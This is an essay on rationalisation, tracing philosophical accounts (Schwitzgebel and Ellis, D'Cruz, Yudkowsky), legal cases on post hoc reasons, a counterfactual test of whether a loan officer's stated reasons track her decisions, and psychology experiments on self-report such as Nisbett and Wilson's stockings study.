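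The complaint about opinions is minor, since Cushman says he is concentrating on actions and will touch only superficially on beliefs and attitudes. The complaint about timing is more serious, because keeping the money is an action and his definition still leaves it out. Dana's reasoning is "post hoc" in the sense that it comes after she has started to favour a conclusion, which can happen before a person acts.

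Cushman's definition works better for cases in which people have no stake in the answer. The shopper who reached for the right-hand pair of stockings and thought of the knit only when the experimenter asked is a rationaliser by Cushman's definition. It is less clear that she is one by Schwitzgebel and Ellis's, because the position of the stockings gave her no stake in the answer and needn't have lowered her standards for judging a knit.

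### Rationalising as pretence

Someone who tells herself "I'm only a social smoker, so I won't get cancer" presumably knows the argument is weak. D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization as performative pretense*, finds it puzzling that she can still use it to reach her conclusion. Nearly all philosophers who write about belief agree that when we consciously deliberate about whether something is true, only considerations we regard as relevant to its truth can lead us directly to believe it. D'Cruz calls this principle *deliberative exclusivity*. In Richard Foley's example, the offer of a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat might give you an economic reason to believe it, but wouldn't persuade you that it is flat. Yet on D'Cruz's account, rationalisers know that the considerations they cite are not sufficient, even though these play an essential part in how they reach their conclusion.

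D'Cruz's solution is that rationalisers are pretending. They deliberate as if they were following the truth, and the pretence gives weak considerations a role they couldn't have in a sincere enquiry. His main illustration comes from the second chapter of Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood has promised his dying father that he will look after his stepmother and half-sisters, and he means to give the sisters £3,000. His wife says that this would impoverish their little boy, that the ladies will live cheaply, and that people live for ever when they are owed an annuity. By the end of the conversation, the couple have agreed that his father can only have meant help such as finding them a small house and sending presents of fish and game.

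In a companion paper, *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense* (2014), D'Cruz compares the rationaliser with two people described by the philosopher Adam Elga. One is Elga's friend Daria, who believes in astrology. When Elga shows her reputable studies that count against it, she concedes that they are weighty and that she has no counterevidence, but she goes on believing because it makes her happy. The other is Elga himself. In his office, he accepts research showing that most people overrate themselves and lowers his opinion of himself, but by the time he makes dinner the correction has worn off. Evidence doesn't constrain Daria's belief at all, and it constrains Elga's only while he is paying attention. D'Cruz thinks it constrains the rationaliser the whole time, but only partly. That fits the Dashwoods, who needed something that would pass for a reason at each step in talking themselves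 out of the £3,000.

Pretence describes the Dashwoods and the smoker well, but it can't be common to all rationalisers. D'Cruz requires rationalisers to know that their reasons are insufficient. The evidence against the defendant is sufficient, so the juror who judged him by his face cannot know that it isn't, and she can find it persuasive without pretending. The same is true of anyone who decides for a bad reason and then happens to find a good one.

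### Reasoning back from the bottom line

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguishes rationalisation from reasoning by its direction. Someone who is reasoning gathers and weighs evidence to reach a conclusion she didn't know in advance, while a rationaliser starts with the conclusion and then looks for arguments to support it.

His earlier essay, *The bottom line*, illustrates this. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one of them contains a diamond. Some unreliable signs suggest which one. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A for the services of a clever arguer. The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then lists above it only the signs that favour box B. A curious inquirer lists all the signs on both boxes, works out what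 they imply, and only then writes that there is an 85 per cent chance that the diamond is in box B.

Yudkowsky argues that once the arguer has written down his conclusion, the arguments he adds above it don't make it any more likely to be true. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be in either box and the bids have nothing to do with where it is. Then the arguer has the same probability *q* of writing "box B" whether or not the diamond is in box B. The chance that it is in box B, given that he wrote "box B", is therefore 0.5*q* ÷ (0.5*q* + 0.5*q*), or one half, the same as before he wrote anything. The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different, so her number is evidence about the boxes. The blue stamp is still evidence too, and a listener could weigh it for herself if she remembered that the arguer had left things out.

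The essay *Against the Bottom Line* replies that nobody can argue without having a conclusion in mind. Its author reaches conclusions by intuition, looks for a chain of reasoning that supports them, and then checks the argument and changes or discards whatever proves defective. A reader of *The bottom line* made a similar point with numbers. Someone pencils in an estimate of 65 when an unbiased estimate would be 45, then works through arguments that bring her down to 55. Her initial answer biased the final estimate, but the arguments also changed it.

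This seems a fair correction. Yudkowsky's arguer writes in ink that can't be erased, and the story depends more on the permanent ink than on the order in which he writes. He is also an odd example of a rationaliser, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis would not call him one, since he works for the highest bidder and needn't believe what he writes.

### Lies, confabulations and wishful reasoning

If the loan officer knows that she refused because of the address but says "income" to avoid a complaint, she is lying. The income is a pretext, a reason she gives to hide the real one. Schwitzgebel and Ellis don't count deliberate lies as rationalisation, because a rationaliser has to accept her own justification. Usage varies, though, and according to LessWrong, the community website that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, people can rationalise consciously. The difficult case is an officer who lies to the applicant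 on Monday, repeats the story to her manager on Friday, and by the following spring remembers the income as her reason. She has given the same false explanation throughout, but at some point it stopped being a lie, and she might not be able to say when.

Confabulation starts with a gap in what a person knows. Jefferson (2018) argues in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality* that its main purpose is to explain oneself, whereas the main purpose of rationalising is to justify oneself. A patient with amnesia who describes a trip to the seaside that never happened is confabulating, but she isn't defending anything. In Jefferson's example of rationalisation, a woman waiting for a friend outside a tube station has just walked past a beggar in the icy rain without giving him anything. Her friend arrives and stops to give the man money. Uncomfortable at the contrast, she tells herself that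 the beggar would only have spent her money on drugs.

If she remembers that she was cold and didn't want to dig out her wallet, the thought about drugs lets her avoid facing that. But if she never considered the matter as she went past and has no idea why she gave nothing, the thought fills a gap in her self-knowledge and also clears her of being mean. Jefferson counts this second case as both confabulation and rationalisation.

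Jefferson also uses "rationalisation" for someone who says that she gave nothing because it was inconvenient, but that this happened to be the right thing to do. In the terminology used here, that is an after-the-fact justification, because she openly admits her reason. Few people would say this. Jefferson observes that it takes a special kind of detachment, since it makes the rightness of the action look like an accident.

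A person can deceive himself without giving any reasons. D'Cruz discusses a stock philosophical example, a husband who goes on believing that his unfaithful wife is faithful because he never asks himself whether she is. A rationaliser has to come up with a justification, and what she believes may be true, as it is in the juror's case. If the husband did ask himself the question, and explained away each late night by the demands of his wife's job, he would be deceiving himself by rationalising. If he merely thinks "she works late" and hurries on to something else, it is hard to say whether he has given himself a reason or avoided the question.

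Motivated reasoning is a broader category than rationalisation. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed evidence that people who want to reach a certain conclusion are selective about what they remember and which rules of inference they apply. She also argued that they can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that looks reasonable. In one of her earlier studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but among men consumption made no such difference.

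Suppose a woman reads the article more critically than usual because she loves coffee and wants to keep drinking it. She finds a real weakness in its methods and doubts the claim because of that weakness. If she mentions the weakness when asked why she doubts the article, she is still giving her actual reason. She would be rationalising if she had dismissed the article on seeing the headline and found the weakness afterwards.

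Dana may be a borderline case. If she would have handed back the $20 had she found no excuse for keeping it, then her excuses helped to bring about what she did. It still seems right to call her a rationaliser if she already wanted to keep the money and used the excuses only to give herself permission. That seems less clearly right if she was undecided until she remembered the wet newspapers.

### Proofs that come after guesses

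A reader of *A theory of rationalization* worried that its four conditions would also apply to a mathematician who believes a theorem, looks for an argument that other mathematicians will accept, and finds a good one. Suppose she notices that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and guesses that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². A week later she finds a proof, which she publishes without mentioning that she first guessed the result. The next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so if the pattern holds for the first *n* odd numbers, it also holds when she adds one more. It holds at the start, because 1 = 1², so it always holds.

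The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach introduced terms for this difference in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). How someone arrives at a theory belongs to the *context of discovery*, and how she shows others that it is well supported belongs to the *context of justification*. One of his examples was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how she presents it in public. Readers understand that a proof need not describe how she found the theorem. The proof justifies her guess after the fact, and it would become a rationalisation only if she claimed that it was how she first came to believe the theorem.

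Schwitzgebel answered the reader's worry differently. He said that once someone finds a good argument properly compelling, it becomes an important new cause of her belief, even if it wasn't one before, so the causes of her belief are no longer very different from the grounds she gives. This works for a mathematician who was fairly confident that her theorem was true and became certain once she had a proof. It doesn't obviously work for one who was so sure from the beginning that the proof made no difference to her. But she isn't rationalising when she publishes the proof either, and the simplest explanation is that she makes no false claim about how she came to believe the theorem.

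### Judges and their hunches

A judge's written opinion is harder to classify, because it looks more like an account of how the judge decided. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, described his own practice in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). In difficult cases he went through all the available material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch, "that intuitive flash of understanding" which connected the question with a decision. He tried to justify the hunch to himself and make it acceptable to his critics only after it had come. He thought that judges decide by feeling, and that the reasoning appears only in the opinion.

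A judge who decides on a hunch may still write an opinion that gives the real reasons for the decision. Hutcheson had his hunch after studying the case, so the facts and the law may well have produced it. If so, his opinion stated considerations that had already moved him. If he had instead taken against the plaintiff because of his accent, the same opinion would hide the real cause. Whether the opinion would also be false depends partly on its wording. "The statute forbids this, so the claim fails" justifies the judgment, whereas "The statute persuaded me" is a claim about the judge, which would be false if the hunch came from somewhere else.

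American judges sometimes say a decision "won't write", meaning that they can't produce an acceptable opinion supporting it. Some of them then change their minds, which shows that their decision was still open to revision while they were looking for reasons to support it.

### When an agency finds a better reason

An American appeals court that thinks a lower court reached the right result for the wrong reason can uphold the result on another ground, without asking how the judge arrived at it. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to do the same for the decisions of government agencies.

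Managers of a company that owned utilities had bought some of its preferred shares while the US Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let the managers' shares be converted on the same terms as everyone else's. It said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those principles didn't forbid the purchases. By then the Commission was also defending its order by citing its experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider this, holding that an agency's order must be judged on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Congress had entrusted the policy choice to the Commission, and a court that upheld the order on a policy ground the Commission had not adopted would be making that choice itself.

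The case went back to the Commission, which reconsidered it and reached the same result, this time relying on its governing statute and its own experience. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. A reason offered too late to support the old order could still support a new one, just as the applicant's income could be the loan officer's real reason for refusing the loan again on Thursday.

In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), the Supreme Court used the phrase "post hoc rationalizations" for arguments that lawyers make for an agency's decision after the agency has made it. Many of these are only after-the-fact justifications in this report's sense, because a lawyer can defend an order without claiming that her argument was the agency's reason for it. The rule against these arguments excludes them because of who makes them and when, so a court doesn't need to investigate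 anyone's motives. For the same reason, the rule doesn't prevent an agency from giving a false reason when it acts.

That problem came up in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Evidence in the case showed that Ross had been interested in the question since shortly after he took office, that his staff had looked for another department willing to request it, and that the Department of Justice made its request only after Commerce had approached it. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a five-to-four majority on this point, concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the matter back to Commerce.

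Roberts did not object to Ross deciding first and looking for a reason afterwards. He wrote that officials may come into office with policies they prefer and ask staff lawyers to find a legal basis for them, and that they may have unstated reasons besides the ones they give. The Court also held that the evidence before Ross was enough to support his decision. But it rejected the sole reason he gave, because that reason didn't fit the record of how he had reached the decision. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action merely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

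The majority relied partly on internal emails and officials' testimony. Courts seldom see such evidence in these cases because they ordinarily refuse to look into an official's thinking without a strong showing of bad faith. An official who had sincerely convinced himself of the voting-rights reason might leave no sign of bad faith.

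## What it takes for a stated reason to track a decision

The judges in the census case could compare the Secretary's stated reason with emails and testimony about how he made his decision. A loan applicant who is told that his income is too low has no such evidence. The officer's explanation is worth believing only if it is connected in the right way to her decision.

A stated reason *tracks* a decision when two conditions hold. First, the decision would have been different if the reason had been absent. Second, the person would have given a different reason if something else had driven the decision.

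Whether a stated reason is true is a separate question from whether it varies with the real reason. Suppose a bank forbids its officers to refuse people because of their postcode, so the officers at one branch say "insufficient references" whenever they do. A colleague who knows the code can tell that the postcode was the reason, even though nobody was refused because of their references. Another officer says "income" every time. She is right when income did decide the matter, but she would have said the same if it had been the postcode.

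The first condition is adapted from David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out. On this theory, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Bondy describes a similar view of the basing relation, on which a person believes something for a reason, roughly, if she is disposed to revise or give up the belief when she loses the reason.

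Whether a decision would have been different without a given reason depends on what we imagine in its place. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have stayed well if she had left the shop with nothing, but she would have been just as ill if she had paid for the cake. Similarly, an applicant refused on an income of £18,000 might also have been refused on £19,000 but accepted on £60,000. An officer who says the income was too low is presumably comparing it with one that would have covered the repayments.

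### Timing and dependence

Neither condition depends on when the person found the reason, so one found early may have no effect and one found late may have a large effect.

| | The decision or belief depends on the reason | It does not depend on the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reason found before | An officer compares an applicant's income with the repayments and refuses the loan. She would have lent to him if he had earned more. | A woman lists the good and bad points of a house and then makes an offer. She fell in love with it at the gate and would have made the offer whatever the list said. |
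| Reason found afterwards | A reader concludes from a bad argument that Pablo Neruda was a great poet. He later drops the argument but keeps the belief, because Neruda won the Nobel Prize. | A juror decides that a man is guilty because of his face. She then finds the evidence convincing, but she would go on thinking him guilty without it. |

To find out whether a woman's list of reasons for buying a house affected her decision, we would have to change something on it, for instance by telling her that the roof leaks, and see whether she still wanted to buy. Finishing the list before she made the offer doesn't show that it mattered, though an onlooker would probably say that she had thought it through.

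In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader believes that all great poets are revolutionaries and that Neruda was a revolutionary. He then notices that it doesn't follow that Neruda was a great poet. He still believes both premises, but his opinion of Neruda no longer rests on them. If a friend now asks why he thinks so highly of Neruda, "because he won the Nobel Prize" is a correct answer, even though he had the opinion first.

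We test what started his belief by asking whether he would ever have formed it without the argument about revolutionaries, and what sustains it now by asking whether he would give it up if he learned that Neruda had never won the prize. Sometimes only the second question has an answer anyone can check. Most people, for example, believe that tigers are native to Asia but have no idea where they learned it. Some philosophers say the belief still rests on the forgotten reason, while others say it now rests on something like a feeling of certainty that has proved reliable before. Either way, someone who says "I must have read it at school" is guessing about how the belief began.

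### Two tests for rationalisation

Schwitzgebel and Ellis, who define rationalisation in terms of a biased search for justifications, suggest two counterfactual tests for detecting it. In Test A, we imagine that the justifications the person gave had not been available to her. She is probably rationalising if she would have stayed about as confident, whether she offered another justification or stopped trying to justify herself. In Test B, we imagine that she had no preference for the conclusion. She is probably rationalising if she would then have thought the same justifications too weak to support the confidence she actually has.

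Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of Mitchell, a graduate student who has to read Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* for a seminar. He loathes the style and doesn't fully understand the book. The first commentary he finds is hostile, and he adopts its arguments at once. He would happily swap them for other hostile arguments, as Test A predicts. If he hadn't disliked Kant's writing, he would presumably have wanted to hear what Kant's defenders say before he was satisfied, as Test B predicts.

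Schwitzgebel and Ellis call the tests "diagnostic" rather than "criterial" because they are evidence of rationalisation and don't define it. A person can rationalise without being detected. Someone who badly wants to reach a conclusion may have to abandon it if she can't find even a passable argument. Her belief therefore depends on having one, and Test A misses her rationalisation. Test B misses rationalisation when someone happens to find reasons so strong that a fair-minded person would have accepted them too.

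The tests can also give false positives, as their own ice-cream example seems to show. The reader who distrusts the manufacturers' study would still distrust it if he hadn't thought of the flaw in the sample, and he wouldn't have accepted such slight evidence of the flaw if he hadn't been suspicious. Both tests therefore count him as rationalising. But he has good grounds for his suspicion, so on their definition he isn't.

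Test A checks for a failure of the first dependence. Neither test checks whether the person would have given a different explanation if something else had led to her decision, which matters a good deal to anyone who has only her explanation to rely on.

### An invented experiment on a loan officer

The figures that follow are invented. A bank suspects that one of its officers refuses people from postcode A because of where they live. An auditor resubmits her old files under new names, each time changing one field at random. The field is either the income, which can be low or high, or the postcode, which can be A or B. The auditor leaves everything else in the file alone and keeps going until every file has appeared about equally often in all four combinations. The officer never notices. She refuses the following percentages:

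| | Postcode A | Postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 80% | 24% |
| High income | 76% | 20% |

Lowering the income raises the refusal rate by 4 percentage points in either postcode (80 − 76 and 24 − 20). Moving the file from postcode B to postcode A raises it by 56 percentage points at either income (80 − 24 and 76 − 20). The officer cites income in 90 per cent of her refusals, whatever the postcode.

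Because these are rates, we have to ask how likely a refusal would have been rather than whether it would have happened. Lewis revised his definition in the same way to allow for chance, so that one event depends on another if it would have been *much less* likely without the other. Changing the postcode lowers the chance of refusal from 80 to 24 per cent, while changing the income lowers it only to 76 per cent. Her refusals in postcode A therefore depend heavily on the postcode and very little on the income she cites.

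Her explanations don't depend on what drove her decisions either. The postcode is the main thing counting against a file in A, and moving the file to B removes it. If her explanations responded to this, she would cite income less often in A than in B, but she cites it 90 per cent of the time in both.

The figures don't show which applicants were refused for which reason. If a low income never helps anyone, about 4 in every 80 refusals of low earners from A would have been approvals had the applicant earned more. But perhaps the officer lends to some low earners out of pity. The 4 points would then be a net effect. For example, low income might cause 10 refusals in every hundred files and prevent 6, so more decisions would have depended on income than the averages suggest.

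The auditor changes the files because the ordinary ones would mislead him. Suppose equal numbers of people apply from each postcode, and that 90 per cent of applicants from A have low incomes but only 10 per cent of those from B do. If the officer treats them exactly as in the table, she refuses

- (0.9 × 80) + (0.1 × 24) = 74.4 per cent of low earners, and
- (0.1 × 76) + (0.9 × 20) = 25.6 per cent of high earners.

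Nearly all of the gap of almost 49 points comes from the postcode, though it would seem to support everything she says about income. The auditor could instead compare low and high earners within postcode A. That would help, but the two groups may still differ in their savings, their jobs or how neatly they filled in the form. When he changes the income at random, it is no longer correlated with any of these differences, including ones he hasn't thought of.

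An applicant from postcode A might say, "If I earned more, I would have got the loan." He could well be right, because if he had earned more he might have moved to B years ago. But although his income may have shaped where he lives, that doesn't make it the officer's reason. To find her reason, we have to change the income she reads on the form and keep the address the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this a "surgical intervention", since it sets one variable directly and leaves the rest of the system to work as before.

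In a 2002 study by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe, participants assessed fictional college applicants, some Black and some white. Some applicants had high entrance-test scores and mediocre school records, and others had the reverse. Participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to rate Black applicants lower. They also tended to say that whichever credential was weaker for a Black applicant, test scores or school record, was the more important one. A participant who cited poor test scores was naming a real weakness, but she would probably have cited something else if the scores had been good.

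In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) report six studies of hiring and college admissions in which people inflated the value of whichever qualifications their preferred candidate had. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) report the same pattern in three studies of hiring for jobs associated with men or with women. Their participants saw no difference between the male and female applicants' strengths, but decided that the job needed whichever credentials the applicant of the favoured sex had. In these studies, the discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

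Timing mattered here because criteria chosen in advance could not vary with the applicant's sex. But they would have achieved nothing if the participants had then ignored them, as the woman buying the house would have ignored her list.

### When either ground is enough

Marion, another invented officer, refuses anyone who has a low income and anyone who lives in postcode A. She reads each file to the end and gives both grounds full weight. One applicant has a low income and lives in A. If the auditor raises his income, Marion still refuses him because of his postcode, and if the auditor changes only his postcode to B, she still refuses him because of his income. Changing one field at a time therefore suggests that neither affected the decision, even though she refused him on both grounds.

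Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, where either the corner legs or the middle one would hold the table up alone. People's reasons often work this way. Someone with two good arguments for a belief would keep it if she lost one, so Test A can make her look like a rationaliser whichever argument she cites.

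The auditor can repair the test by removing the other ground before he changes the one he is testing. He moves the applicant to postcode B and then compares a low income with a high one. Marion refuses the low earner and lends to the high earner, so income makes a difference to her decision. To test the postcode, he gives the applicant a high income and then compares A with B. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) applies the same method to a forest fire that started when lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, either of which would have burned the forest down on its own. The fire depends on the lightning when nobody drops a match.

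Even in postcode B, where the postcode gave the officer in the experiment no ground for refusal, low income raised her refusals by only 4 points. This comparison also rules out the excuse that income matters a great deal to her and the postcode merely hid its effect.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, treats overdetermination differently. His definition no longer lets us suppose that the other factor was absent when it was in fact present. The lightning and the match together are the cause of the fire, because the forest would have survived only if both had been missing. Each by itself is only part of a cause. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) applies his definition and reaches the same conclusion. Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. The choice of definition makes little practical difference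 for Marion's applicant, because either way the auditor has to look at what happens when both fields change.

### Reasons that were only in reserve

Colin, at the next desk, reads each form from the top, starting with the address. If the address is in postcode A, he stamps the form "refused" and reads no further. If it is in postcode B, he reads the income and refuses anyone who earns too little. He and Marion make the same decision on every possible combination of income and postcode.

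When Colin refuses a low earner from A, he hasn't seen the applicant's income, so "your income was too low" was not his reason, even if he says it was. But the method that worked for Marion gives the wrong answer here, because if the auditor moves the applicant to B and then varies the income, Colin's decision changes, which wrongly suggests that income was part of his reason for the original refusal.

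This is *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces an effect before another that would have produced it too. Halpern discusses the usual example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and smashes it, but Billy's would have smashed it a moment later. To show that Suzy's throw still caused the break, Halpern holds fixed some of the things that actually happened. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so we keep that fact and ask what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown. The bottle would have survived, so her throw broke it. If we hold fixed that Suzy's rock hit and take away Billy's throw, the bottle still breaks.

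In Colin's case, we hold fixed that he never turned the applicant down on income, perhaps by imagining that someone had covered the income line on the form. If the address had been in B, he would have found nothing to object to and would have approved the loan, so his refusal depends on the postcode. If we instead hold fixed that he refused on reading the address, and raise the income, he still refuses.

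Since Marion and Colin make identical decisions, the auditor could not tell them apart however many files he altered. He would need evidence of how they reach those decisions, such as whether Colin ever looks at the income on the form. For the same reason, researchers who study language models sometimes alter the model's written reasoning as well as the question.

Marshall Swain designed his theory of basing so that a belief can be based on a reason that did not produce it but would have in other circumstances. He was responding to Lehrer's case of a lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of fortune-telling cards, although he also has a sound proof. Swain asks us to suppose that the lawyer had no faith in the cards but still accepted the proof and still believed his client innocent. The wish that had kept the proof from persuading him must then be gone too, and the proof would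 have produced the belief. Swain calls such a reason a *pseudo-overdeterminant* and concludes that the lawyer's belief is based on the proof.

The example of the student who calculates a pendulum's swing time from its length comes from Joseph Tolliver's objection to this theory. Tolliver argued that if she had not measured the length but still held both beliefs, her belief about the swing time would have led her to her belief about the length. Swain's theory then implies that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the swing time, when she actually does the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Swain could reply by limiting which other changes we may imagine, since the student would have to make a new inference to get from the swing time to the length.

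Even if that reply works, Swain's theory seems too generous a test of what people say about their reasons. Suppose the evidence would have convinced the juror who condemned the defendant on sight if she had never seen his face. The theory then appears to imply that she believes him guilty on the basis of the evidence. But the evidence is like Billy's rock. She could truthfully say that it would have convinced her, which may reassure the other jurors about the verdict, though that doesn't mean it did convince her.

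Sometimes altering a reason reveals more than removing it. In an example that Lewis discusses, soldiers hear a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!", and they advance. They obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major, but they would have advanced without him. Lewis's solution was to vary the orders. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the sergeant could have changed what the soldiers did by shouting a different order a little sooner, so Lewis needs some way of saying which alterations are too remote to count. Still, a soldier who says "the sergeant told us to" has given the wrong reason, and an experimenter who only silenced one man at a time would not discover this.

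### Partial causes and lucky reports

Petra refuses an applicant only if he has a low income and also lives in postcode A. Income and postcode both pass the simple test, because changing either one gets the applicant his loan. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) has a matching version of the forest fire, in which two arsonists each light a match and the fire would die down with only one. If Petra tells an applicant that his income was too low, she is right that he would have got the loan with a higher one. But she leaves out that she lends to people in postcode B with the same income, which he would surely want to know.

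*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gives a measure of responsibility, taken from Halpern, that reflects how easily a change in one ground would have undone the decision. In the simplest cases, it is one divided by the number of things that would have to change to prevent the outcome. When either the lightning or the arsonist would have been enough on its own, both would have to change, so each scores a half. Each of Petra's grounds scores 1, since changing either would have prevented the decision. Her two scores add up to 2, so they can't be each ground's share of the decision.

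Someone who offers a consideration as *the* reason for a belief usually implies more than that it contributed. Kevin McCain's causal theory of basing also requires more. The person's reasons must together be enough to sustain the belief if every other direct cause were removed. Suppose a father believes that his son will pass an exam, partly because of the son's marks and partly because he longs for it. On McCain's theory, the marks can be his basis if they would have convinced him without the longing, even if the longing would also have been enough without the marks. If he needed both, he doesn't believe it on the basis of the marks in the sense that would make the belief justified, and "because of his marks" overstates their role.

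The officer in the experiment sometimes gives the right reason. Of every 100 low earners from postcode B, she refuses 24, and about 4 of those refusals depended on income, assuming again that low income never helps anyone. When she tells one of the 4 that his income was too low, she is right and may be sincere. But he cannot know he is one of the 4, because she gives nearly everyone the same reason.

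Suppose equal numbers of low earners apply from each postcode, and she cites income in 90 per cent of their refusals in both. Before she gives a reason, the chance that a refused low earner comes from A is 80 ÷ (80 + 24), or about 77 per cent. After she cites income, it is (0.9 × 80) ÷ (0.9 × 80 + 0.9 × 24), which is also about 77 per cent. The listener therefore learns nothing from her explanation about whether the applicant came from A, the postcode that counts against them.

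Whether a report was true only by luck matters in practice, because people act on the reasons they hear. An applicant who is told that his income was too low may take a second job and apply again next year. This is sensible if the officer's explanations track her decisions. Otherwise, the second job will probably do him little good, and moving house would have helped him more.

### Neurons, computations and reasons

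Some people object that talking about reasons in this way is out of date. When the officer refuses a loan, neurons fire in her brain and send signals down her arm, and she stamps the form. If those neurons are enough to produce the refusal, the applicant's low income seems to play no part in causing it.

Some of the neural activity is how the officer takes in the income and weighs it. Lewis's definition of causal dependence applies only to distinct events. You wouldn't have written "Larry" if you hadn't written "rr", but writing "rr" didn't cause you to write "Larry", because it was part of writing the name. For the same reason, we shouldn't follow the objection in treating her weighing of the income and the brain activity that carries it out as separate, rival causes, like the two arsonists.

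The neural description may even be a worse answer to the applicant's question. If a few of her neurons had fired slightly differently, she would very likely still have refused him, whereas a higher income might have got him the loan. A full account of her brain would include what made the difference, but he would struggle to find it among all the details that didn't affect the decision.

However, a discovery about someone's brain can show that her stated reason is wrong. If a tumour made the officer refuse everyone, a higher income would not have helped the applicant, and "your income was too low" would be false as an explanation. The tumour would rule out that explanation because her decision would not depend on his income. The same would be true if a quarrel at lunch had made her refuse everyone.

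Suppose a computer program scores loan applications. Its programmer can describe each refusal as a series of multiplications and additions. "It refused the applicant because his income was low" can also be true, provided that a higher income would have changed the result. But if the program multiplies income by zero before adding it to the score, income was not why it refused anyone.

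## How well people can report the causes of their choices

The auditor could check the loan officer's explanations because he could change her files. Psychologists have done similar checks on real people. They change something that might affect a choice, see whether it does, and compare the result with the reasons people give.

The most influential argument that people are bad at reporting the causes of their choices is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They held that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. A man asked why he enjoyed a party might say that he liked the people there. He may think he is looking into his own mind, but Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, came up with a plausible answer, and quickly checked that no one he strongly disliked was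 there.

Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper "Telling More Than We Can Know" argues that we explain our own behaviour with the same theories of cause and effect that we would apply to anyone else, many of which we learn from our culture. These theories are often right, so our explanations often are too. If a stranger hits a man, the man will correctly say that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow. But anyone who had heard about the blow could have given the same explanation, so its being correct doesn't show that he observed the cause in his own mind. Someone who relies on a general theory can also be wrong about what caused his behaviour, because he will give the same explanation even when the theory doesn't apply.

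### Stockings, detergent and two cords

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in shops, under the guise of a consumer survey, which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it. In a second study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the right. The researchers discovered the effect by accident after trying unsuccessfully to manipulate how the garments smelled.

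Another study used word association. Eighty-one male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to prompt particular answers. For instance, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The eight cue pairs raised the share of target answers from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

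When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students had noticed an influence. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by their estimate of the number the cue had influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, so for some words nobody reported the influence, and for others far more students reported one than had probably been influenced.

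The students' own explanations may have been better than this makes them sound. If learning the word pairs never stopped anyone from giving a target answer, about half of the students who gave one after learning the matching pair would have given it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be the right explanation. Nisbett and Wilson similarly conceded that the influences they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, and that people may often have been right to say that something else mattered more.

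The psychologist Norman Maier had found a more striking error in 1931. He hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. People quickly found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and Maier kept asking for a different one. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set a cord swinging as he walked past. Within 45 seconds, the person typically tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other.

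When people were asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me". One of them, a psychology professor, said he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly under a third mentioned Maier's hint, the swinging cord. Maier also used a decoy hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had established was no help. The people who saw the decoy before the real hint all said that the decoy had helped them and that the swinging cord had played no part.

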